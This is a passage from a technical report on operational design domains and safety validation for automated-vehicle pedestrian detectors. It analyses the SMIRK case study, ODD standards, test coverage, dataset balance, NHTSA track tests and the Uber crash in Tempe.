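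Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such an improvement in *FogTTA*. They trained a modern detector on labelled street scenes in clear weather, then showed it unlabelled foggy scenes one at a time, each only once. Their method uses two copies of the detector. The "teacher", whose detections are also used for driving, labels each new image. The "student" learns from those labels on a version of the image heavily altered by colour changes, blur or erased patches. After each image, the teacher's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. At ten images a second, the original parameters would make up only about 37% of this average after 100 seconds, although the student also starts as a copy of them.

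The researchers then tested the detector on separate foggy images. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, over all confidence thresholds.

| Detector | People | Riders | All eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images only | 52.7 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Trained on clear images, then adapted online in fog | 53.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
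| Trained on labelled foggy images | 57.1 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Adaptation improved detection of every class. It achieved most of the gain that labelled foggy images would have given for riders, and about a quarter of that gain for people. The adaptation ran on an ordinary graphics card from 2017 while the detector kept working in real time. This is good evidence that learning without labels can help a detector in fog.

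The fog result is weaker evidence for a safety argument. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, states: "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." In this case, the images used for adaptation were the clear training images with synthetic fog added. The detector had already learned the correct boxes for those scenes, so its own labels were probably better than they would be on an unfamiliar street. Average precision also depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes. If adaptation lowered every score by a tenth, average precision would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold would miss more people. A safety case must therefore include the miss rate at the threshold the car actually uses, in clear weather as well as fog, because the adapted model will still be running when the fog lifts.

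Training on labelled foggy images before release added 4.7 points over all classes, about three times as much as online adaptation. In the same comparison, three earlier adaptation methods, all built on older types of detector, scored between 28.7 and 33.7, while the newer detector scored 56.1 without adapting. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptation methods, because the detectors differ, but it suggests that a better detector can matter far more than adapting a weaker one. For conditions that developers can foresee, such as fog, offline training looks like the better choice. Adaptation has more to offer in conditions that nobody foresaw, but developers have no tests for those conditions to show whether it worked.

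Some methods try to keep the benefit of adapting to new conditions while limiting what the detector can learn. Li and colleagues attach a small set of extra parameters, an adapter, to the detector. A second network, which they train before release and then freeze, generates new values for the adapter from the current image. They report that this works on several sequences of changing conditions. In the published version, the adapter also learns during use, so the method still involves online training. If developers removed that step and any randomness, the system would be a fixed function that they could test before release, and it would still adjust to the weather.

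A model that keeps adapting may also become unstable over time. *CTTA-T* (2025) compared adaptation methods on short and long sequences of tasks. On the difficult tasks, all the existing methods eventually collapsed because of errors in their own labels, while the new method stayed stable or declined only slightly. A method can therefore look good in a short test and fail in a longer one, which matters for a car that may drive for years. The study used models for understanding text, so the result does not predict how often a pedestrian detector would collapse.

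Much of the disagreement is about whether the safety target is an average across the fleet or a limit for each car. Suppose a fixed detector misses 3% of people in fog. An adaptive one misses 2% in 99 cars out of 100, but in the remaining car it collapses and misses 60%. Its average is 2.58%, so it misses fewer people across the fleet, and someone who wants to minimise total deaths could reasonably prefer it. But a safety case usually has to support a claim about every car, and the collapsed car would violate almost any limit. The adaptive detector would be much easier to defend if the car could recognise the collapse and return to the released model. That is difficult without correct labels, because a collapsed detector can be very confident.

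### Weak points of a fixed model

Even with an unchanged parameter file, the car may not run the function the developers tested. Its computer may use different hardware or software, and small differences in arithmetic can change the result near a threshold. SMIRK accepts boxes that score at least 0.448. If the box around a person scores 0.449 on the developers' computer but 0.447 in the car, the car misses a person the tested system would detect. Both use the same file, so the fingerprint check would not detect the difference. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to record which hardware and software libraries the safety case assumes, and to show that any difference, such as a newer version of a library, does not undermine the safety requirements.

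A fixed model also repeats its mistakes in every car. Suppose a detector always misses people in a certain costume, which appears in one of every ten million encounters with pedestrians. One car that encounters ten people a day would encounter the costume about once in 2,700 years. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would miss someone about every ten days until the developers released a new model. Online training would probably not help, because hardly any car would encounter the costume twice, and a car that missed the person would have no label to learn from. The developers have a better chance of finding the fault if they receive reports of collisions and near misses from the whole fleet. Because every car runs the same model, they can reproduce the miss from one recording and correct it for all 100,000.

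## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions for which the developers claim that a detector's test results hold. For a fixed detector, those results carry over to the road only if its inputs there are like those in the tests.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International sets out six levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can restrict weather, place and time of day, or require that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. *J3016* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

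The manufacturer chooses the ODD, so it describes the conditions the system is intended for. A system may work well outside its ODD, because manufacturers sometimes set limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue. It may also fail inside its ODD, and the safety case has to show that such failures are rare enough.

A feature has only one ODD, however many conditions that ODD contains, and all of them have to hold at once. If *x*ⱼ is the current value of attribute *j* (speed, for instance) and *A*ⱼ is the set of permitted values, the car is inside the ODD when

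*x*₁ ∈ *A*₁ and *x*₂ ∈ *A*₂ and … and *x*ₘ ∈ *A*ₘ.

An ODD can be much smaller than it looks because all of its conditions must hold at once. If ten independent conditions each hold for 90% of driving time, all ten hold at once for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of that time. Real conditions are not independent, since rain, dark skies and wet roads tend to occur together, so developers need to measure how much driving time the ODD actually covers.

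The levels depend on who does the driving. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, although at Level 3 a person has to be ready to take over. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have limited ODDs. A Level 5 system would work wherever a typical human driver can drive. The level alone is a poor measure of a system's capability, because a narrow ODD can make a high level easy to reach. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met Level 4 for decades.

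### Emergency braking and the levels

Borg and colleagues describe SMIRK as a Level 1 system, but under the current J3016 it can count only as Level 0, to which the concept of an ODD does not apply. Level 1 requires sustained control, such as adaptive cruise control continually adjusting the car's speed to the traffic. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so SAE International excludes it from driving automation. The definition of Level 1 that Borg and colleagues quote does not mention sustained control and uses "driving mode", a term from the first version of J3016 that ODD later replaced, so they probably relied on an old edition.

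SMIRK therefore has no ODD in J3016's sense. The term is still useful for emergency braking, because developers design any driving function for some set of conditions, and AMLAS requires a description of the operating environment at every level of automation. But J3016's expectations about ODDs do not apply to emergency braking. Manufacturers design Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor their ODD limits and prevent operation outside them. An emergency brake usually stays ready throughout a journey, and its driver may never have heard of its ODD. For SMIRK, the ODD limits what the developers claim. The system does not switch itself off outside those conditions, and none of its published components checks the weather or the speed limit.

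### How developers write an ODD

The definition does not prescribe a list of attributes. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A framework for automated driving system testable cases and scenarios*, provided one for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It has six headings:

- **Physical infrastructure:** the type of road, its surface, edges and geometry.
- **Operational constraints:** speed limits and traffic conditions.
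- **Objects:** signs, other road users and obstacles.
- **Connectivity:** links to other vehicles, roadside equipment or a remote operations centre.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, light and particles such as smoke or dust.
- **Zones:** regions, school areas, construction sites and other places with their own rules.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published another list as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It has three main branches. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as roads and junctions. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and connectivity, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. This work contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (August 2023). BSI then turned its own document into a guide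 to the international one. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) drops what ISO 34503 has replaced and adds examples, more detail on grammar, and new attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians.

The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 is out of date, so developers writing an ODD today would take the taxonomy from ISO 34503 and use the 2025 guide to apply it. The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO publishes a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it has marked for revision.

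ISO wrote ISO 34503 mainly for Levels 3 and 4. It sets requirements for a hierarchy of attributes and the format of the definition, but does not cover how a car should monitor those attributes. In a hierarchy, developers can permit a whole branch, such as rain, or only part of it, such as rain of up to 2 millimetres an hour. The second is much easier to check. PRISSMA, a French research project, has proposed a three-level taxonomy with a metric for every attribute.

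Developers also need a rule for conditions the ODD does not mention. They can treat anything not expressly permitted as outside the ODD, or anything not expressly excluded as inside it. If they forget about hail, the first rule makes the ODD slightly too narrow, while the second means they have claimed that the system works in hail. The first rule is safer, although no list can cover everything a road might contain.

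Some limits apply only to combinations of conditions. A function might permit up to 90 km/h on a dry road but only 60 km/h in rain. Separate ranges for speed and weather cannot express this, because they would either allow 90 km/h in rain or forbid it on a dry road. The ODD needs a conditional statement (if it is raining, the speed must not exceed 60 km/h). In the formula, a set of permitted combinations replaces the separate sets *A*ⱼ.

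### What an ODD is not

The ODD differs from the conditions a car actually meets, which engineers call its operational domain. A commuter who leaves home at seven on November mornings drives in the dark, even if the ODD excludes darkness. The operational domain also changes without any decision by the developers, for instance when a school opens beside the road. If the developers have tested the whole ODD, the share of use outside it corresponds to *q* in the formula by Kläs and colleagues. Estimating that share requires data on how people use the car.

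An ODD exit occurs when the car's current conditions stop falling within the ODD, though the moment is not always clear. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires visible lane markings. When the markings fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using a digital map or following the car ahead. SAE International does not necessarily count such a brief change as an ODD exit, but it would be one under a strict reading of the formula, because one of the conditions has failed. Developers who want to allow short gaps should state how long they may last.

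A test scenario describes a sequence of events. In one SMIRK scenario, a person starts 5 metres from the edge of the road, 40 metres ahead of the car, and crosses from the left at 2 metres a second. The ODD covers this scenario and many others without describing any of them. A scenario can also begin inside the ODD and end outside it, which lets developers test how the car handles the transition.

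The training distribution consists of the kinds of image in the training data and how often each occurs. An ODD does not specify how often anything occurs. For example, it may permit people who stand, walk and run without stating whether 30% or 0.3% of them run.

An input can therefore be unlike the training data while the car is inside the ODD. Borg and colleagues count male road workers among the pedestrians in SMIRK's ODD, but no road worker appears in the training images, and the anomaly detector often rejected images of the male road worker. A car can also be outside the ODD while its input resembles the training data. At 90 km/h, SMIRK would be outside its ODD, but a single image from its simulated camera would look much the same as at 60 km/h, so a check on images alone would not detect this.

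### How a detector gets its domain

An ODD is defined for a driving function, and a detector has to work in the ODD of every function that uses it. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, motorway assistance, a traffic jam system and automated parking, much of which may run on the same hardware and software. A detector shared by all four would need evidence that it works in every condition that any of their ODDs permits. For parking, it might have to find a child two metres away who is partly outside the image, while motorway driving requires it to find adults at well over 100 metres.

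In an automated vehicle of Level 3 or above, emergency braking is part of the driving system, so the pedestrian detector has the same ODD as that system. That ODD might cover a whole city at night.

Some conditions in an ODD mainly affect parts of the function other than the detector. A steep downhill slope lengthens the braking distance but may barely change how a person looks. Factors such as clothing, posture and camera height matter greatly to the detector but may not appear in the ODD. The SMIRK team put several of these into its requirements for the detector and its data. Developers therefore cannot determine from an ODD alone what the detector has to recognise.

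### SMIRK's ODD

Borg and colleagues based SMIRK's ODD on the NHTSA framework and chose ideal conditions so they could complete a safety case. They keep the full specification with the code and summarise it under four of the six NHTSA headings. The table lists each condition in that summary and the difficulties it removes.

| Condition | What the detector does not have to handle |
|---|---|
| Rural asphalt road with a single lane, clear markings, a gravel shoulder and open green fields | Shop windows, posters of people, and street furniture that hides or resembles a person |
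| Speed of at most 70 km/h | People who are still very far away, and therefore very small in the image, when the car has to respond |
| No surrounding traffic | Cyclists, people getting out of cars, and people who step out from behind a parked van |
| No objects except at most one pedestrian | Groups, overlapping figures, prams and dogs |
| A pedestrian who stands still or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Sprinters, and people who stumble or turn suddenly |
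| Clear daytime weather, overhead sun, headlights off | Darkness, rain, fog, glare and long shadows |
| No airborne particles that leave dirt on the sensors | Smeared or partly blocked images |

The speed limit matters because of the camera's resolution. SMIRK's images are 752 pixels wide and cover 45 degrees, so an adult 1.8 metres tall is about 20 pixels high at 80 metres. At 100 km/h, the four-second warning would come at 111 metres, where the same adult would be about 15 pixels high. With a higher speed limit, the detector would have to recognise smaller figures or the car would need a better camera.

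The condition on constant speed and direction mostly helps the radar program. The detector processes one image at a time, so speed affects it only through posture, such as a runner's stride. The time-to-collision calculation, however, assumes constant motion, so the warning could come late if someone waits at the roadside and then runs out.

Read literally, the condition on objects excludes traffic cones. This conflicts with another part of the safety case, where Borg and colleagues describe the simple shapes in their braking tests, including cones, as objects that can appear in the ODD. If cones were outside the ODD, braking for one would not count against the system's claims. The condition makes more sense as a limit on road users that still allows stray objects.

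The rating of ghost braking as potentially fatal also seems better suited to an ordinary road than to SMIRK's ODD, which has no other traffic. The most obvious way for ghost braking to kill someone is a collision with a car behind. If the team had applied the ODD strictly, they might have rated ghost braking as less severe, which would have weakened the case for two checks that can cancel a correct detection.

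### Borderline cases

A person lying on the road appears to be inside SMIRK's ODD, which permits one stationary pedestrian and, at least in the summary, does not mention posture. The requirement for the detector covers only upright poses, and Borg and colleagues explain that they did not design SMIRK for people who are sitting or lying down. Missing this person therefore would not violate the posture requirement, but it would violate the top-level requirement to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which makes no exception for posture.

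Adding "upright" to the ODD would make the documents consistent without making anyone safer. It would also set a bad precedent, because a detector could never fail inside its ODD if developers could add a condition for every case in which it fails. A better rule is to include only conditions whose violation a driver or another component could notice before someone is in danger. A driver can notice rain or excessive speed in time to take more care. Nobody can know in advance that a person is lying beyond the next bend, so it is better to treat this as a case the detector has to handle, or as a declared weakness of the system.

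**A second pedestrian** clearly puts the car outside its ODD. SMIRK might still brake correctly, since its detector can return several boxes for one image, but the safety case does not cover this situation. The condition is hard to use in practice, because a car that relies on its detector to count people will not notice a second person the detector misses. The summary also does not specify how near the second person has to be, so under a literal reading, a farm worker 300 metres away in a field would put the car outside its ODD. The performance requirements apply only to pedestrians on or close to the road, and the ODD needs a similar limit.

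Low sun violates the condition of overhead sun, but the summary doesn't say how low is too low. In Lund, the Swedish city where several of SMIRK's developers work, the sun is never directly overhead. At noon it stands about 58 degrees above the horizon at midsummer, when a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 1.1 metres. At midwinter it stands at 11 degrees, and the shadow is more than 9 metres long. The lack of a minimum angle causes no difficulty in the simulator, but on a real road the developers would need one, and probably a separate limit for sun shining directly into the camera.

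**A person more than 80 metres away.** This person is inside SMIRK's ODD, which has no condition on distance. Missing them usually breaks no requirement, because the car is still too far away to trigger the four-second warning. At 70 km/h, for example, a car needs about 5.1 seconds to reach someone standing 100 metres ahead.

An exception is someone running towards the car. If the person runs at 15 km/h, the limit in the ODD, they and the car approach each other at 23.6 metres a second, so the four-second warning comes at about 94 metres. The general requirement to identify pedestrians applies from that point, but the numerical limits on errors apply only from 80 metres. For about 0.6 seconds, or six images, the detector has to find the runner with no stated standard of reliability.

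## How the domain limits what the detector is validated for

Developers define an ODD by roads, weather and speeds, but they train and test a detector on images. So they turn each condition in the ODD into requirements on the detector and its data, then produce a set of images and test the detector on parts of that set. If they omit a condition at any of these steps, it is still part of the ODD, but they have no evidence that the detector can handle it.

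### One condition, from the ODD to the tests

The table follows one condition in SMIRK's ODD, the speed of the pedestrian, through the documents of Borg and colleagues.

| Step | What it contains for pedestrian speed |
|---|---|
| ODD attribute | Standing still, or moving at a constant speed below 15 km/h |
| Safety requirement | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar warns of a collision within four seconds |
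| Robustness requirement | Identify people in any upright pose |
| Data requirement | Images of people at every pace, from standing still to running at 15 km/h |
| Data set | Simulated people moving at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres a second |
| Test slices | Walking (below 3 metres a second) and running (3 or more) |
| Result for the detector alone | Finds 97.6% of walkers and 98.7% of runners |

Pedestrian speed affects the detector only through posture, so the team linked the speed limit for pedestrians to the requirement on upright poses. The highest pedestrian speed in the data is 4 metres a second (14.4 km/h), just below the limit.

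The data requirement includes people standing still, but the script that generated the images has no speed of zero. All 202,712 images of pedestrians in the verification data show someone walking (145,866) or running (56,846). To support its claim that the data covers every pace, the team used a chart of box shapes, which vary as arms and legs move, but such a chart can look complete even if the data includes no one standing still. Only three of the 25 system tests with pedestrians include a stationary one, and SMIRK avoided a collision in all three.

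This gap is probably small in the simulator, because a slow walker passes through poses close to standing. It could be larger on a real road, where people standing still also lean on gates or bend over their phones. Borg and colleagues describe stationary pedestrians as a known difficulty for some detection systems.

Many of SMIRK's requirements are based on those Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for a system that detects people at pedestrian crossings. The SMIRK team kept the general requirement to perform in every situation within the ODD and adapted most of the data requirements to a country road. The requirement on upright poses comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team added the data requirements on pace and viewing angle, and replaced the word "sufficient" in the originals with more specific terms. For example, the data had to include "all types of pedestrians" in the ODD,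 a requirement that someone else can check.

### Four properties of the data

The SMIRK team grouped its data requirements under four properties that AMLAS also uses: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

Data are relevant if they resemble what the car's camera will deliver on the permitted roads. Every SMIRK image has to show a road that fits the ODD, from the position of the car's camera, with at most one pedestrian. The team therefore left out snow. Paterson and colleagues add that developers who reuse data from another project need to argue that the data suit the new one. SMIRK's images fit the simulator well, but the simulated car stood still while the team collected them. A real camera on a car at 70 km/h vibrates, which blurs its images, so images from a parked car would be less relevant.

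Completeness means covering the whole ODD, including combinations of conditions. SMIRK's data had to include people at distances from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle at which the camera can capture someone upright. Completeness is harder to define for things that are not people. The SMIRK team trained the detector on a few images without pedestrians: 1.75% of the total had nothing in them and 0.23% had a cylinder. They found the cylinders essential for teaching it to distinguish people from simple shapes. The training images included no cones, spheres or pyramids, and the detector on its own still mistook some of these for people. A real street contains far more objects that resemble a person, and Borg and colleagues consider how to specify such examples for simulated data an open question.

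Balance concerns how often each kind of person or situation appears. The situations that matter most for safety are often the hardest to collect, as Paterson and colleagues point out. The SMIRK team compared its eight figures with Swedish statistics on collisions between vehicles and pedestrians:

| Group | All accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young people up to 19 | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
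| Men | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

The team modelled the data on fatal accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias. The resulting proportions describe the full set of images, not the training data alone, because the team split the images by human figure. The detector learned from two men and one woman, so its training data are not balanced by age. The only child is in the verification data, where it appears in a third of the images.

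Accurate data have correct labels. The SMIRK team followed Gauerhof and colleagues in requiring each bounding box to contain the whole person and to be at most 10% larger in either dimension than the smallest box that would. An adult 80 metres away is about 20 pixels high, so the box can be at most two pixels too tall. The simulator meets this requirement automatically, but people labelling real images by hand would find it much harder.

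Public data sets of real images can also fail to cover a broad ODD. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu compared eight pedestrian data sets, published between 2010 and 2020, with a list of ODD conditions. Three include rain and three include night, but Hsu found no snow, fog, smoke or dust in any of them, and no record of whether the headlights were on low or high beam. One set comes from the Los Angeles area alone, another from 27 German cities and a third from 31 cities in 12 European countries. Hsu relied on the published descriptions, which may not mention a few snowy images. A developer whose ODD includes snow would still need to find or collect many more images of it.

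### Gaps inside the ODD

Hodge and colleagues describe the relation between the ODD and a trained model as a set of regions. *W* is everything the system could encounter in the real world. The ODD, *C*, is a region within *W*, and *M* is the part of the ODD that the model represents. Inside *M* there are further gaps, which they label *B*. They illustrate the regions with a detector for traffic signs:

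- A Chinese sign is outside *C* if the developers built the car for the European market.
- A rare European sign is inside *C* but outside *M* if the training data contained too few examples for the model to learn it.
- A sign falls in *B* if the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model failed to learn that particular sign.

SMIRK has possible examples of both kinds of gap. Its ODD includes people standing still, but its data does not. The training scenarios do include people who are only partly visible at the edge of the image, but the detector misses them unusually often.

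The gaps can dominate the error rate even if the car rarely meets them. Let *c* be the share of encounters within the ODD that fall outside *M*, and *b* the share that fall in *B*. If the miss rates in these two regions are *r*_c and *r*_b, and the miss rate in the rest of *M* is *r*_m, the overall miss rate is

*r* = *c* *r*_c + *b* *r*_b + (1 − *c* − *b*) *r*_m.

Suppose *c* is 1% and *b* is 0.5%, and the detector misses 30% of people outside *M*, 50% in *B* and 0.1% everywhere else. The overall miss rate is then about 0.65%, and the gaps cause 85% of the misses although they make up only 1.5% of the encounters. If the test data have the same gaps as the training data, the developers will measure a miss rate of only about 0.1%.

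Developers cannot see the borders of these regions directly. When a detector misses a pedestrian, they may not know whether it lacked examples or failed to learn from the ones it had. They can test this by adding suitable images and retraining. If the misses continue, the fault is more likely in the model or its training.

An ODD does not specify how often each permitted situation occurs, so the same detector can have very different miss rates within it. Over all distances in SMIRK's verification data, the detector alone missed the child in 6.1% of images, the woman in 0.11% and the construction worker in 0.08%. The average is 2.1% with equal numbers of each. If those rates held, the average miss rate would be about 4.9% on a road where 80% of the pedestrians were children and the rest women, and about 0.1% on a road with only adults, though both roads could satisfy the same ODD. The differences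 are smaller near the car because most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away.

The mix can also change over time. Hodge and colleagues call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, *p*(x), changes but the probability of each label for a given input, *p*(y|x), stays the same. This could happen inside an ODD if a school gave all its pupils reflective vests. In a concept shift, *p*(x) stays the same but *p*(y|x) changes. For example, if developers decided to start counting people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the old labels for those riders would be wrong even though the road looked the same.

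### How much of the ODD the tests cover

The SMIRK team generated its scripted pedestrian scenarios from a regular grid. For a person crossing the road, the script combines four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, which gives 280 scenarios from each side. For a person moving along the road, it combines four speeds with seven positions across the road, which gives 28 scenarios towards the car and 28 away from it. That makes 616 scenarios for each of the eight figures, or 4,928 in total.

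This grid covers every combination of its variables, but most other features of the scene have only one value. Adding the height of the sun, the road surface, the background and the tilt of the camera, with three values each, would have multiplied the number of scenarios by 3⁴ = 81, to 399,168. The images and their labels would have needed about 15 terabytes instead of about 185 gigabytes.

The stop sign detector described by Paterson and colleagues raises the same difficulty. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 over stated ranges of six conditions. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four values each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. Testing each value separately takes 21 sets of images. Testing every combination takes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 sets, although some combinations may be impossible. The requirement does not specify which the developers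 must do. Testing each value separately could miss that a detector copes with heavy rain and with darkness but fails when it rains at night.

Developers often reduce the number of tests by pairwise selection. They choose a small set of scenarios in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs at least once. This finds faults that depend on one condition or on two together, but it can miss those that need three. The SMIRK team used it for the system tests, in which the simulated car drives and brakes. They described each scenario by six attributes:

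| Attribute | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Where the pedestrian starts across the road | 3 |
| Distance from the car | 3 |
| Pedestrian figure | 6 |
| Pedestrian speed | 3 |
| Direction of movement | 5 |
| Car speed | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 2,430 combinations, from which the team selected 25 tests, about 1%. Each test covers 15 of the 216 pairs of values, so a small set of tests can cover many pairs.

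Twenty-five tests are too few for the complete pairwise coverage that Borg and colleagues claim. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each test can cover only one. The published list covers 21 of the pairs. Only one test, with one of the six figures, has a person moving straight towards the car. In about half the tests, the car's recorded starting speed is also outside the planned range. For example, the car started at 3.7 metres a second in a scenario planned for 15 to 20.

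SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 tests, but this 92% is not an estimate of how often it would do so on a road, because the team chose the scenarios for variety, without regard to how often each would occur. One of the two collisions happened in the only test with a person moving straight towards the car, so the tests contain no successful example of that direction. The team then repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every number. SMIRK passed these tests, but in the scenarios with pedestrians it only had to start braking to pass.

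### Three people in 208,884 images

Of the 208,884 verification images, 202,712 show a pedestrian, always one of three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child or a construction worker. Because the figures repeat, the number of independent tests is somewhere between three and 202,712.

Statisticians often estimate the amount of independent information in such data with the formula

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

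Here *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number of images of each person, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same person. If ρ is 0, the person's appearance makes no difference. If it is 1, appearance alone decides whether the detector finds them. SMIRK has about 67,571 images of each figure, so the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of independent images |
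|---|---|
| 0 | 202,712 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 |

Even a slight correlation removes nearly all the apparent evidence. The 3/*n* bound on the miss rate therefore depends on the effective number of images, which may be thousands of times smaller than the actual number. Three figures are too few to estimate ρ with any confidence, but it seems to be well above zero, since the child accounts for 97% of the detector's misses.

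More images of the same figures would barely help. If ρ is 0.1, 2,000 images showing 100 people 20 times each would be equivalent to about 690 independent images, compared with 30 for SMIRK's entire verification set. To support a claim about people in general, developers should therefore focus on including more people.

The small number of figures also limits what the team can learn from its test slices. The team reports separate results for men, women and children, but each slice contains only one figure. The "men" slice, for example, contains only a construction worker, whom the anomaly detector often rejected. A difference between slices could come from sex or age, or from clothes, height or hair, so the results are weak evidence about whether the detector works equally well for men and women.

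### Weak spots inside the domain

SMIRK's detector finds 84% of occluded pedestrians (866 of 1,031), compared with 97.9% of all pedestrians. "Occluded" here means that the person's bounding box touches the edge of the image, usually because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The data contains no pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, because the ODD excludes other traffic. The requirement to include partial views comes from Gauerhof and colleagues' work on pedestrian detection at crossings. In SMIRK's much emptier domain, it covers little more than people cut off by the edge of the image.

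The overall figure of 97.9% includes people more than 80 metres away. Within 80 metres, the detector alone finds 99.9%, which makes the contrast with partly visible people sharper. The detector missed 165 people at the edge of the image and 165 people within 50 metres, which suggests that all its misses at close range were at the edge. On the internal test data, it found only 78% of people at the edge, so the weakness is not limited to the three verification figures.

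Someone at the edge of the image can still be in danger. At a distance of 10 metres, the camera's view is about 8 metres wide, so a person who walks in from the edge at 2 metres a second reaches the middle of the lane in about two seconds. A car at 20 km/h covers the 10 metres in 1.8 seconds, so it could hit the person.

Partly visible people make up only 0.5% of the pedestrian images. If the detector had missed every one of them, the overall figure would have dropped from 97.9% to 97.5%, and nobody would have noticed the failure. This is the main reason to report results for slices of the data. But developers can test only the slices they think of, and Borg and colleagues had none for standing people.

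SMIRK also detects children less reliably when they are far from the car. With the anomaly detector active, it finds the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres but only 76% beyond that. Borg and colleagues count the more distant images as outside the ODD, although the ODD's published summary sets no such limit. A child 1.2 metres tall is only about 14 pixels high at 80 metres, and nothing changes abruptly at that distance, so the detector may do worse between 70 and 80 metres than the 99.4% average suggests.

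### Real cars on a test track

Tests of real cars show much larger differences between conditions. Hsu analysed NHTSA-supervised track tests of 11 cars from the 2020 model year, built by ten manufacturers. The cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road, stood facing away or walked away from the car. The tests included no bad weather, other traffic or street lighting. The table shows how many runs produced a collision warning, totalled from Hsu's results for all 11 cars.

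| Light | Dummy crossing | Dummy standing or walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 96 of 104 (92%) | 78 of 86 (91%) |
| Night, high beam | 79 of 96 (82%) | 80 of 95 (84%) |
| Night, low beam | 54 of 81 (67%) | 48 of 71 (68%) |

Light affects these totals a great deal, but the dummy's movement hardly affects them because individual cars had opposite weaknesses that cancel out in the average. In daylight, car 4 warned in none of its six runs with a crossing dummy and in all six of its other runs. If movement made no difference to that car, a split this complete would happen by chance about twice in a thousand such experiments. Car 7 warned in all 11 crossing runs but in only one of the other five. Across all three kinds of light, car 5 warned in all 28 crossing runs and in seven of the other 19.

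A missing warning does not prove the detector missed the dummy, because other software may have classed a warning as unnecessary. The cars are also six years old, and newer ones may do better. The tests are still good evidence that a system can work reliably in one kind of encounter and fail in another in the same light and weather. An ODD that specifies only roads, light and weather would not distinguish between the two kinds of encounter.

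Car owners seldom see an ODD, but their manuals list some of the system's limits. Cars 6 and 8 both failed to warn in all 11 of their runs with low beams. The manual for car 8 lists darkness as a limit. The manual for car 6 lists severe weather, people carrying luggage and people less than a metre tall, but not darkness. Assuming that Hsu numbered the cars the same way throughout, this failure was a declared limit for car 8 but not for car 6, so only car 8's owner could have learned from the manual not to rely on the system at night.

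### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, after dark and away from a crosswalk. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unspecified object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would move into the car's path.

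The pedestrian was inside the car's operational design domain. Uber had mapped the route and approved it for automated driving, it was testing there at night, and the road and weather were within the conditions the car was supposed to handle. But the investigators found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians who, like her, cross away from a crosswalk.

A written exclusion of pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, like adding "upright" to SMIRK's ODD, would not have made anyone safer. People do this on ordinary city streets, so a car that cannot handle it should not drive itself there. An ODD could reasonably have excluded that whole type of road, because the car can check which road it is on before anyone steps out.

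More training images would have addressed only part of the problem. If the training data contained few examples of people pushing bicycles, this may well be one of the gaps that Hodge and colleagues describe. But the designers' assumption about where people cross affected the software that predicts movement, and it would have remained even if the detector had recognised her perfectly. The investigators also found that the car's supervisor was looking at a phone, and they identified this failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. A scenario test with someone crossing between crosswalks could have exposed the faulty assumption before the car depended on the supervisor to compensate for it.

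## What the detector does outside its domain

In Tempe, the car was inside its ODD, on a road where Uber had approved it to drive itself. The developers make no claim about what happens outside the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still hold there. The detector will not necessarily fail outside the ODD. SMIRK's requirements allow a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres inside the ODD, but the rate outside could be 2%, 30% or 100% without contradicting the safety case.

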